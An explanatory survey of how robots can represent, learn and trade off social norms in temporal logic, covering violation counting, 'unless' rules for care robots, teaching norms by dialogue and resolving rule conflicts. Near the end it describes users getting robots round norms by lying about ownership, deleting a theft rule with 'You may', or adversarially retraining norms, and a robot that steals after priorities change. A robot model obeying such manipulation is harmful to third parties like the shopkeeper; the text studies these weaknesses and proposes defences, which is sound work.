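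A formula that begins with F can become true only once, so it doesn't distinguish one interruption from ten. Neufeld and colleagues solve this by returning the automaton for each specification to an earlier state after a violation. If the duty was immediate or had a deadline for achieving something, the automaton returns to its starting state, where it can detect another violation. If the duty was to maintain something, the automaton returns to its state just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. A robot that talks for five moments when it should be silent therefore commits five violations.

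With this method, the trace {interrupt}, {interrupt}, {end} contains two violations of V1 but only one of V2, because the automaton for V2 records only whether an apology is due, not how many are. One apology can also settle both interruptions, which seems reasonable when someone interrupts twice in one conversation.

Counting gives a total of two both for two interruptions with apologies and for one interruption without an apology. If people consider the interruption without an apology worse, the designer has to give V2 a larger penalty than V1. Learning methods use such specifications in this way.

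Neufeld and colleagues warn against rewarding compliance instead of counting violations when a norm is conditional. An agent complies with such a norm whenever its condition has not been triggered, so it could collect rewards just by prolonging its run. Another approach, in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), extends a branching-time logic with violation conditions, deadlines, and conditions for repair and punishment, so that a formula can link one norm to the violation of another.

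### Three ways to treat a permission

A permission doesn't require anything, so it has no violation specification. Suppose a robot has the rule G ¬lab, and its owner spells out the exception for fires by saying, "You may go in if there's a fire." A translator could treat this permission in three ways.

| Treatment | Rule afterwards | Entry without a fire | Entry during a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write no formula | G ¬lab | violation | violation |
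| Delete the prohibition | none | allowed | allowed |
| Add an exception | G (lab → fire) | violation | allowed |

If no existing rule forbids the action, the translator can write no formula, because the robot could already do it. Deleting the rule makes sense when the owner has changed their mind altogether and says, "You may go into the laboratory from now on." Only the exception has the intended effect here. To choose correctly, the translator needs the robot's other rules as well as the new sentence.

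Neufeld and colleagues write the exception as a separate formula. The prohibition keeps its violation specification, F lab, and the permission gets an exception specification, F (lab ∧ fire), whose weight is equal and opposite. If the agent loses one point for entering the lab, it gains that point back when it enters during a fire. Because the permission is separate, it can start later or end without anyone rewriting the prohibition. In one of their simulations, a merchant may not gather wood, but after 15 time steps it may gather some if it has none. It passes the first tree, takes wood from the second and then obeys the prohibition again.

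Adding weights is risky when permissions overlap. Suppose the robot may also enter with an escort, and this permission has its own exception specification. If the robot enters with an escort during a fire, it loses one point and gains two, for a net reward of one point. A single specification, F (lab ∧ ¬fire ∧ ¬escort), avoids this because it only determines whether the entry was a violation.

An exception to one rule can also affect others. If the robot may interrupt people to warn them of a fire, V1 becomes F (interrupt ∧ ¬fire). Whether V2 must change too depends on whether the robot should still apologise. Governatori distinguishes duties that arise from an act itself from those that arise only if the act was a violation. For example, someone who collected information lawfully has no duty to destroy it. If the duty to apologise also arises only from a violation, V2 needs ¬fire too. If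 good manners require an apology even for a justified interruption, V2 should stay as it is.

### Rules with "unless"

Care robots provide a more realistic test of exceptions. Researchers developed SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, so that lawyers, philosophers and other experts could write requirements in structured English. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for a nursing-home robot. The robot should open the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

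Before compiling such a rule into logic, Troquard and colleagues have to settle what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then attend remotely, so the implication is not part of the sentence's meaning. They define "P unless Q" as ¬Q → P, which leaves open what happens when Q is true. "P unless Q, in which case R" specifies this by adding Q → R.

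The compiler applies these definitions from one exception to the next. A rule with condition C₀, duty O₀ and two exceptions, C₁ and C₂, becomes three separate statements:

- If C₀ and not C₁, then O₀.
- If C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁.
- If C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂.

For the curtain rule, C₀ is a request, C₁ is "undressed" and C₂ is "highly distressed".

(ask ∧ dressed) → must_open

(ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed) → (must_not_open ∧ must_explain)

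(ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed) → must_open

A standard solver can now work out the robot's duties from what the robot senses. If an undressed user who isn't highly distressed asks the robot to open the curtains, the solver derives that the robot must leave them closed and explain.

These formulas are in ordinary propositional logic, which has no temporal operators. They determine which duties exist now, and a separate planner has to find a way to carry them out. The names of the propositions express the "ought", since *must_open* means that the robot has a duty to open the curtains, not that it opens them. This avoids Governatori's objection, because *must_open* can be true while the curtains stay shut. But the solver doesn't use the meanings of the names, so two rules could produce both *must_open* and *must_not_open* without a contradiction unless someone adds a formula that excludes the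 combination.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue that "unless" is too confusing and replace it with "if … then … else". When the user has made a request, their version of the curtain rule gives the same decisions about opening as the "unless" version. As printed, however, their rule leaves out the request, so a robot following it literally would open the curtains whenever the user was dressed.

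Their other criticism concerns words such as "dressed" and "highly distressed", which are matters of degree. They propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In their example, the user gives a shirt a score of 0.4 and trousers 0.5, and counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. A shirt and trousers are enough, but a sock and a hat are not. The robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so the scores end in a yes-or-no decision. A labelling function could do the same calculation and pass the result to an ordinary formula, as it does for the meaning of "near".

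### Exceptions that change over time

A timed version of the SLEEC language brings the rules closer to temporal logic. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define its rules over finite traces in which every moment has a clock time. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. Their tool moves the exception into the trigger and then translates the rule into a first-order logic with explicit times. In the notation of signal temporal logic, with time in minutes, the same rule is

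G ((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → F[0,30] open)

The formula checks the user's clothing only at the moment of the request. Suppose a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains and starts to undress five minutes later. The robot must still open the curtains, and the formula allows it to do so while the user is undressed. To prevent this, the expert needs another rule, G (open → ¬underdressed). The robot must then wait until the user is dressed again, and if that takes more than 30 minutes, it can't obey both rules.

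The language also has an "otherwise" construct for fallbacks. An expert could require the robot to call for support within ten minutes of a fall, or otherwise sound an alarm. Feng and colleagues count the rule as fulfilled if the robot misses the call but sounds the alarm, so calling in time and sounding the alarm rank equally. In the simplified form of the language that their tool analyses, a fallback can follow only a duty to do something. A prohibition such as "don't interrupt" therefore needs a separate rule requiring an apology after an interruption.

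In nine case studies, eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped them find 62 problems. In one of the paper's examples of such problems, a robot must call for support within ten minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Together, these rules make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay with the user for half an hour, even though each rule may seem sensible on its own.

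*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a different translation for the same kind of rule, into a timed process algebra, which is a language for describing interacting processes. A model checker then tests the translated rules for consistency. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) builds on Troquard and colleagues' translation to enforce rules while a system runs.

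### What to store with the formula

To follow "Don't interrupt people" as its community does, a robot needs a record that contains more than a formula. A record for an office might look like this.

| Part of the norm | What the robot stores |
|---|---|
| Context, action and exception | F (speaking ∧ interrupt ∧ ¬fire) |
| Duty after a violation | F (interrupt ∧ ¬fire ∧ ((¬apologise) U end)) |
| Force | a penalty for each violation |
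| Community | the group of people whose norm this is |
| Prevalence | an estimate of how many of them obey it |

Temporal logic covers only the first two rows. A debating club might use the same two formulas with a much smaller penalty.

The user's words can supply some of the missing information. Malle, Bello and Scheutz found that people largely agree on how to order expressions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", so a translator could turn the choice of expression into an initial penalty. Prevalence has to come from outside the sentence. Malle and colleagues suggest that designers provide a starting value, which the robot updates by watching people and asking them about their norms.

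## How can a person teach an agent social rules by talking to it?

Few people could fill in such a record by hand, but most could tell a robot what it must not do. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lets a user add and remove norms in English and ask the robot why it acted as it did. The system extends the language component of DIARC, the architecture used in the 2009 office robot.

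In one example, a robot goes shopping for its owner in a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both but has given the robot enough money for only one. The robot has a shopping rule, to leave the store with everything, and a stronger theft rule, not to leave with anything it hasn't paid for.

### Rules about any object

Plain LTL would need a separate theft rule for each product. The researchers instead use violation enumeration language (VEL), which extends LTL with variables that can stand for any object. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, write the theft rule and then the shopping rule like this:

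⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))

Here *leave* is true when the robot walks out, *holding(o)* is true while it holds object o, and *bought(o)* stays true once it has paid for o. The angle brackets mark o as a "costly" variable, so the penalty for breaking the rule is the number of objects for which the formula is false. VEL also has the ordinary quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). With ∀o, the shopping rule would be all or nothing, so a robot that couldn't get both items would have no reason to get either, whereas counting gives it a reason to get one.

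| What the robot does | Cost under the theft rule | Cost under the shopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| buys one item and leaves with it | 0 | 1 |
| buys one item and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| steals both | 2 | 0 |

The theft rule has the higher priority, so the planner compares the values in that rule's column first, and no number of extra items can make up for one theft. The robot therefore buys one item. In the example it chooses the glasses, though either item would do. Rules of equal priority have weights and can trade off against each other.

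Like the knocking rule, the theft rule forbids an action until the robot has done something else. It doesn't need W because *bought(o)* records that the robot has paid, just as *knocked* recorded the knock in the GR(1) version.

### Adding, removing and testing rules

The system parses sentences with a combinatory categorial grammar, as the 2009 parser did, and another program translates the result into VEL. For example, "leave the store while holding something" becomes ∃x F (leave ∧ holding(x)). No word in the English phrase corresponds to F, so the program adds it. The first words of the sentence determine what the system does with the formula.

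| The user begins with | Effect |
|---|---|
| "you must", "you should", "you have to" | adds a requirement |
| "you mustn't", "you shouldn't", "you can't" | adds a prohibition |
| "you don't have to", "you can not" | removes a requirement |
| "you may", "you can" | removes a prohibition |

The table treats "can't" and "can not" as near opposites. "You can't leave" forbids leaving, while "you can *not* leave" allows the robot to stay. Speakers mark the difference by stress, so a speech recogniser that writes "can not" when the speaker said "can't" would turn a new prohibition into an attempt to remove a requirement.

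After the shopping trip, the user says, "You must not leave the store." The robot adds G ¬leave and can now list three rules. When the user asks which ones it broke, it says that it failed to bring the watch and that it left the store, although no rule forbade leaving at the time. The system judges past behaviour by the current rules. This helps a user see what a new rule would have required, but people don't normally say that someone "broke" a rule that didn't exist yet. When the user then says, "You may leave the store," the robot deletes the formula.

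A user can also try out a change before making it. If the user says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", the robot replies that it would have only the theft rule, would have left the store, and would have broken no rules. The user may not have realised that without the shopping rule the robot has no reason to buy anything. As with a distinguishing trace, the user judges a behaviour instead of a formula. The user can then make the change permanent by saying "Make it so".

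### Answering "why"

A "why" question takes some fact about the robot's behaviour for granted. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, write that fact as a formula ψ and answer the question in three steps:

1. The system checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If not, the robot corrects the user.
2. The planner looks for any behaviour that would have made ψ false. If there is none, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible.
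3. Otherwise, the system adds ¬ψ to the rules, with a higher priority than all the others, and plans again. It then compares the new plan with what the robot did.

The new plan must make ψ false, even if that means breaking other rules, but it breaks them as little as possible. When the user asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the new plan is to pick up both items, buy the watch and walk out. In this plan the robot steals only one item, because it could have paid for the watch.

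| Question | What the system finds | The robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | ψ is false | It bought the glasses. |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | no alternative | That was impossible. |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | an equally good alternative | It could have avoided this without breaking more important rules. |
| Why did you not leave the store while holding everything? | a worse alternative | That would have broken more important rules. |

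The user can then ask how the robot would have done it, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. It can't explain why theft is worse, because the ranking is just a number someone assigned. It also can't explain why buying both was impossible, because the system doesn't work out that money was the obstacle.

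The quantifiers in these questions are easy to get wrong. Someone who asks "Why didn't you buy everything?" assumes that there is something the robot never bought, ∃x G ¬bought(x), while someone who asks "Why didn't you buy anything?" assumes that it bought nothing, ∀x G ¬bought(x). In the paper's table of sample questions, the formula for the question about leaving with everything is ∀x G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x)), which means that the robot left empty-handed. It left with the glasses, so the system should have rejected this question at step 1. The answer printed beside the question fits a formula with ∃ instead of ∀, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

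The method works only if the result of every action is certain. Its running time can also grow exponentially with the number of rules, which matters little with two rules but could be a serious problem for a household robot with fifty.

### Turning formulas back into English

To list its rules, the robot has to translate in the other direction. For the theft rule, the steps are as follows:

1. Replace the costly variable with "for every": ∀o G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)).
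2. Move the negation to the front, which turns G into F and ∀ into ∃: ¬∃o F (leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)).
3. Build a clause. An action without a negation becomes the main verb, and the other parts follow "while" or "which": "leave the store while holding o, which I have not bought".
4. Replace the variable with a noun phrase, here "any thing" because the formula is negative.
5. Drop the "eventually", apply the negation and add "must".

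The result is "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought." The order of the parts in step 3 matters, because starting with *bought* would produce a stranger sentence about having bought things while leaving.

Step 1 loses some of the meaning. It expresses the shopping rule as a duty to leave with everything, although the formula only requires leaving with as many items as possible. The researchers accepted this to keep the sentences simple. But their grammar for the dialogue system contains ∀ and ∃ and no costly variables, so a user who repeats the robot's own sentence back to it may create the stricter rule, under which leaving with one item is no better than leaving with none.

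Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on 89 people recruited online. Each person read five transcripts and rated on five-point scales whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms. One group read the full explanations. A second group read explanations with the formulas inserted almost word for word, as in "always not leave the store and holding the glasses and not bought the glasses". A third group read short handwritten answers that didn't mention any particular rule.

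The full explanations scored higher than both alternatives on the two questions about understanding. People also trusted the robot that gave full explanations more than the one that recited formulas, but the difference in trust between full explanations and short answers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The participants only rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the robot would do next. They also read finished conversations instead of talking to the robot themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people can teach it a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues also warn in the 2020 paper that the study doesn't validate their method for finding explanations.

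### What a user can't say yet

Each norm in the dialogue system has a single G or F in front of a conjunction or negated conjunction, and each predicate takes at most one object. The system can express "Don't interrupt people" as G ¬(speaking ∧ interrupt), but it can't express "If you interrupt, apologise", because G (interrupt → F apologise) has one temporal operator inside another. It can express "Knock before you enter" only if a programmer has already given the robot a predicate such as *knocked*.

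The user has to specify a norm exactly to remove it, which makes exceptions awkward. No stored rule matches "You may go into the laboratory if there's a fire", so the user would have to delete G ¬lab and add G ¬(lab ∧ ¬fire). The grammar allows this, but it takes some thought. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a later version could look for approximate matches or ask which rule the user means.

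New norms also outrank old ones. If the owner cancels the shopping rule one day and restores it the next, the restored rule is now the newest and outranks the theft rule. On its next trip the robot buys one item and steals the other, even though neither change mentioned stealing. The researchers propose that the robot show how it would behave with the new norm at different priorities and ask which behavior the user prefers, so the owner in this example would see the theft before it happened.

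### Treating a sentence as evidence

Kasenberg and colleagues' robot treats "you must not" as a command that changes its rules. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, treat the same sentence as evidence about what people approve of, which the robot must weigh against other evidence. Their system stores each norm in a frame with four slots:

- **Behaviour**, such as eating.
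- **Context**, such as on a bus. This slot can stay unspecified.
- **Evaluation**, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible.
- **Prevalence**, on a scale from "never" to "continuously".

A parser analyses the sentence, and hand-written rules fill the slots. "Should", "must" and plain commands such as "Walk in the hallway" give the value "obligatory", while "can" and "may" give "optional". Words such as "often" and "rarely" fill the prevalence slot. "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" go into different slots of the same frame, so they don't contradict each other. The frame doesn't record how strong a duty is, since "should" and "must" have the same effect.

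Contradictions arise when people disagree about the same slot. The system combines their statements with Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that can leave part of the belief uncommitted. Each statement gives 0.9 to its own answer and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. In Olson and Forbus's example, a bus driver says, "You may eat on the bus", and a friend says, "You should not eat on the bus." To combine them, the system multiplies their numbers:

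- Both statements count: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The answers conflict, so the system discards this part.
- Only the driver's counts: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "optional".
- Only the friend's counts: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "impermissible".
- Neither counts: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which stays uncommitted.

Dividing what is left by its total, 0.19, gives about 0.47 for each answer and 0.05 uncommitted. Another friend then says not to eat, a stranger says the robot *should* eat, and a sign says it can. "Optional" and "impermissible" end up at about 0.48 each and "obligatory" at 0.04. The system believes an answer only if its score is at least 0.9, so it has no settled view. (The score is halfway between the support for an answer and the most that the evidence allows.)

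One more "you can" would bring "optional" to just over 0.90, no matter who said it. The driver may have some say over what people do on the bus, but the driver's word counts for no more than the stranger's.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 235 sentences. A hundred introduced norms, half about what people should do and half about what they commonly do. The other 135 introduced none, although some were deliberately similar to those that did, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The system recognised all hundred norms and wrongly found a norm in four of the other sentences. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But Olson and Forbus had written or simplified many of the sentences and made sure the rules covered their patterns, so the test shows that the method works on suitable sentences but doesn't show how well it handles ordinary speech. They also point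 out that the system can't criticise what it learns, so it would adopt sexist norms if given enough sexist statements.

### Learning duties by watching

People learn many norms without anyone stating them. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe an agent that learns norms by watching others who already follow them. If the agent has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. Once it sees a different action in the same state, it treats both as permissible. It treats any action it has never seen there as forbidden, unless it has other evidence.

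They tried this in a simulated supermarket. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to fetch a shopping basket, with a small penalty for every step and a large one for breaking a norm, such as bumping into a shelf. From 1,000 of its trips, the learner derived a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had a choice to make. From the start of its own training, it then reached the basket nearly every time and broke no norms, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to reach the basket as reliably. The comparison doesn't count the 2,500 practice runs the demonstrator needed first.

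Most of the 278 "duties" probably only reflect the demonstrator's efforts to take the shortest route. It tended to turn the same way on the same square, and the learner inferred that it was obliged to. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one. This confusion is harmless when the robot is fetching a basket, but it matters if the robot has to explain its actions or judge others, because it would treat a shopper who takes a longer route as having done wrong.

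The rule can also cause the opposite error, because it assumes that everyone the agent watches obeys the norms. If one shopper jumps the queue, the agent treats queue-jumping as permissible, and no later observation can change that. Olson and Forbus's frames avoid this problem because seeing an action affects only its prevalence.

Scheutz and Little also look for more general duties. Their program finds places that several shoppers passed through and checks which facts changed between one such place and the next. From just two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. The sequence is sensible, but the simulator also offers carts, so these two shoppers only happened to use baskets. A shopper who finds nothing they want also has no duty to buy something.

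### "Do not steal"

Neither trip contains a theft, so observing them can't teach the learner that stealing matters more than other actions it hasn't seen. It avoids stealing only because it forbids every unseen action, including walking down an unused aisle. A single sentence can single out theft, cover objects the robot has never seen, rank the prohibition above other rules, and provide for events too rare to observe, such as a fire.

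But the sentence "do not steal" doesn't describe what stealing looks like. Scheutz and Little ask how it connects to behaviour, and in their simulator a programmer made that connection by writing a monitor that reports a violation whenever a player leaves with unpaid food. Kasenberg and colleagues' theft rule also depends on a programmer's definitions of *leave*, *holding* and *bought*. A translator could turn "Do not steal" into G ¬steal, but if the labelling function never marks anything as *steal*, every trace satisfies the formula. Even a good definition misses some thefts. A robot that puts the watch in a trolley and pushes it out of the store may not count as *holding* it, and a player who eats food in the aisle doesn't leave with it.

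Instructions and examples can each supply some of the information the other lacks. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a robot that picks up a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey and that this is why the robot must not pick it up. The system in the paper can accept a general rule directly or infer one from a series of such corrections. If earlier examples contradict a rule that a user gives it, the system narrows the rule, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it.

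The robot still has to estimate whose mug it is from the object's position and colour and from who handled it last. In a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, the system learned its rules from permissions about individual blocks. When it had permissions for every block and was certain who owned each one, its rules predicted 99.5 per cent of the permissions correctly. When it had the same permissions but was only 40 to 80 per cent sure who owned each block, the figure fell to 88.9 per cent, so the loss came from uncertainty about ownership.

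### Who may change the rules?

In one of Tan and colleagues' demonstrations, a man asks the robot to throw away an object that belongs to someone else. The robot refuses, but when he claims that the object is his alone, the robot throws it away. The robot has learned the norm correctly, but it accepts anyone's claims about the facts, so the man can get around the norm by lying.

Anyone who can talk to Kasenberg and colleagues' robot can remove its rule against theft, without lying, by saying a sentence that begins "You may". The researchers suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove norms, and that some moral norms should perhaps be permanent. Restricting removal to trusted users would stop a passing stranger, but those users would presumably include the robot's owner, who could still remove a rule that protects the shopkeeper, who takes no part in the conversation. The owner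 can reasonably cancel the shopping task because the owner set it, but a norm against stealing belongs to a whole community, and one member can't abolish it by telling a robot to ignore it.

Psychologists who study moral development draw a similar distinction by asking children whether an act would be all right if an authority allowed it. Permission can make it acceptable to eat with one's fingers, which is a matter of convention, but not to hit someone. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, build this distinction into their norm learner. It starts with five fixed principles, which require helping others and forbid harming them, treating them unfairly, and hindering their freedom or their access to resources. No amount of testimony can override a verdict that the system can derive from these principles, but it learns everything else from what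 people say.

For example, the system's background knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. From these it concludes that kicking dogs is impermissible, however many people tell it otherwise. To test this, Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from psychological studies and trained the system on reversed verdicts, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers became obligatory. They report that the system with the principles still judged the moral cases correctly and accepted the reversed conventions. However, they had changed some of the moral and conventional labels to agree with their principles and added missing concepts to the system's knowledge by hand, which made the test easier.

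The protection depends on the quality of that background knowledge. A user who can't overturn the principle about harm might still get around it by persuading the system that a dog isn't an agent. The principles can also be too rigid, because a ban on one kind of act covers every example of it in every context. If the system classifies injections as harm, nobody, including a patient who needs one, can teach a nursing robot that it may give them.

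## What does an agent do when its rules conflict?

An agent can learn every rule correctly and still be unable to obey them all. Suppose the office robot has a stricter version of the knocking rule, "Don't go in until someone answers", and the rule about calls for help:

(¬enter) W answer

G (call → enter)

If someone is calling from inside at moment 0 and nobody has answered a knock, the robot must break one of the two rules. An MDP planner maximises the probability of satisfying both formulas, but here that probability is zero for every policy, so every policy achieves the maximum. Driving up and down the corridor therefore scores as well as rushing in or waiting for an answer. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) calls any situation in which this maximum is zero a "norm conflict".

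A probability slightly above zero helps very little. If the robot has one chance in a thousand of obeying both rules, the planner will choose actions that preserve that chance, regardless of what happens in the other 999 cases.

### Paying to ignore a rule

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent ignore a rule at chosen moments, at a price. The violation cost of a trace is the smallest price at which the rest of the trace satisfies the rule. In symbols, for a formula φ and a trace τ,

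Viol(φ, τ) = min Σ γᵗ, with the sum over the moments t in J

where the minimum is over all sets J of moments such that τ satisfies φ once those moments are removed. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. It makes later moments cheaper and keeps the total finite even if the agent breaks a rule forever. Each rule also has a weight, and the total cost of a trace is

w₁ Viol(φ₁, τ) + w₂ Viol(φ₂, τ) + …

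The agent minimises the expected value of this total.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the person keeps calling until the robot enters. The robot can go straight in, or it can knock and wait for an answer.

| Trace | Cost under "wait for an answer" | Cost under "go in at once" |
|---|---|---|
| {call, enter}, { }, { }, … | 1 | 0 |
| {call, knock}, {call}, {call, answer}, {call, enter}, { }, … | 0 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |

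In the first trace, removing moment 0 removes the only entry, so the rest obeys the first rule. In the second, the robot is late at moments 0, 1 and 2, so all three must be removed. If the weights are 2 for waiting and 1 for helping, the traces have penalties of 2 and 2.71, so the robot goes straight in. If the weight for waiting is 3, the penalties are 3 and 2.71, so it waits. If the calls continue and the robot never enters, its penalty under the second rule is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

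Like counting violations, these penalties rank an interruption with an apology above one without, because the first is penalised only under G ¬interrupt, while the second is also penalised under G (interrupt → F apologise).

Under violation cost, a violation is worse the longer it lasts, but a brief theft may be worse than a long awkward silence. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, say the assumption about duration is probably false of real moral norms and suggest that their approach could use other measures. They also call it debatable to discount future wrongs, since discounting gives the agent a reason to postpone a violation. If they used the average cost per moment instead, a temporary violation would not matter.

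Removing moments from a trace also can't add an event that never happens. If the office is locked, no set J makes the trace satisfy F deliver. The planner assigns the same maximum cost to every state from which success is impossible even if the agent ignores rules. If the delivery is impossible from the start, the planner therefore again rates all policies as equally bad, even if some also break other rules.

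### Finding the cheapest policy

The planner can't list every trace, so it builds the choice of when to suspend each rule into the product construction. At each step, the agent also chooses whether to *keep* or *suspend* each rule. If it keeps a rule, the rule's automaton moves as usual. If it suspends the rule, the automaton stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The planner then computes the lowest expected penalty V from each product state by value iteration, which starts with rough estimates and improves them repeatedly.

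For a world state s and automaton states q, the estimates have to satisfy

V(s, q) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min [weights of suspended rules + γ V(s′, q′)]

The sum is over the possible next states s′. The inner minimum is over which rules to suspend, which the agent chooses after seeing s′. When the robot enters without an answer, its automaton would normally move to *violated* and stay there. If the robot suspends the rule, it incurs the weight once and the automaton remains in *not yet answered*, so the rule still applies to the next entry.

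While it acts, the agent reconsiders which past moments to leave out, because a later event can change which choice was cheapest.

The time and memory this method needs grow exponentially with the number of rules. Each added rule enlarges the product and doubles the combinations of *keep* and *suspend* that the agent must consider at each step, so ten rules give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this makes the method impractical on real systems.

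### The vacuum cleaner and the broken glass

The demonstration in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* uses a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, which it shares with a person who wanders between them. The researchers gave it up to four rules and chose the weights by hand:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
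| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The robot faces a conflict even with the cleaning rule alone. The person keeps making messes, but the robot has to stop cleaning to recharge. It suspends the rule long enough to recharge, because a flat battery would permanently stop it from cleaning. The other three scenarios use more of the rules, with γ = 0.99.

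| Situation | Costs compared | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot will evaporate in three steps | waiting 2.97, vacuuming 200 | waits, and cleans the other room if necessary |
| There is broken glass on the floor, and the robot can't warn the person | ignoring it for one step at least 5,001, vacuuming 200 | vacuums up the glass and is damaged |
| There is broken glass, and the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | warning and leaving the glass 103.96, vacuuming 200 | interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

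The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 times the 0.125 probability that the person walks in. In the last scenario, the interruption adds 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, because the person is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives. The other 100 is the total discounted penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever, 1/(1 − 0.99).

That 100 depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With γ = 0.999, the penalty for leaving the glass would be about 1,004, and the robot would vacuum it up instead. A designer who adjusts γ for technical reasons could change the robot's priorities without noticing.

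Kasenberg reports that the results in every test matched the researchers' intuitions about the right behaviour. The researchers had chosen the weights themselves, so the match shows that the algorithm makes the trade-offs they intended, but not that other people would want the same trade-offs.

### Learning the weights by watching

What people do when rules conflict gives some evidence of their priorities, even though few could say whether an injury is 40,000 times as bad as a dirty floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz use demonstrations of this behaviour to estimate the weight of each rule. The learner receives a list of possible rules and assumes that the demonstrator follows them as well as it can. The weights must be non-negative, and they can be required to add up to 1 because only their ratios affect behaviour.

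For each product state in the demonstrations, the learner treats all the actions it has seen there as equally acceptable. It then computes what each action would cost under some candidate weights, and converts the costs into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(−β cost(a)) / Σ exp(−β cost(b)), with the sum over all actions b

A higher β makes the action with the lowest penalty more probable. The learner gradually changes the weights to reduce the mismatch between these probabilities and the demonstrator's behaviour.

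The researchers tested the method on a grid of nine cells. The demonstrator started in the bottom-left corner. One rule was to be in the "good" cell in the top-left corner at all times, and the other was never to be in the "bad" cell between those corners. The learner also had two decoy rules that required the opposite. For each set of weights, the learner saw ten runs of ten steps each.

| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | What the demonstrator does | Weights learned |
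|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | goes through the bad cell | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | goes round through the centre | 0.32, 0.67 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | goes round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.90 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | ignores the good cell | 0, 0.93 |

In the first three cases, the learned weights reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, the learner also gives a weight of 0.07 to the decoy "never be in the good cell" and chooses some wrong actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low. But a demonstrator who never tries to reach a cell also behaves much like one who isn't allowed there.

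In the first row, the true weights are equal, but the learner gives the good cell twice as much weight as the bad one. Both sets of weights lead to the same route on this grid but could lead to different routes on another, so copying behaviour isn't enough. More varied demonstrations would narrow the range of possible weights, and the researchers suggest that an agent could invent new dilemmas and ask people about them. The demonstrations came from the researchers' own planner, which follows the assumed model perfectly, whereas people are less consistent.

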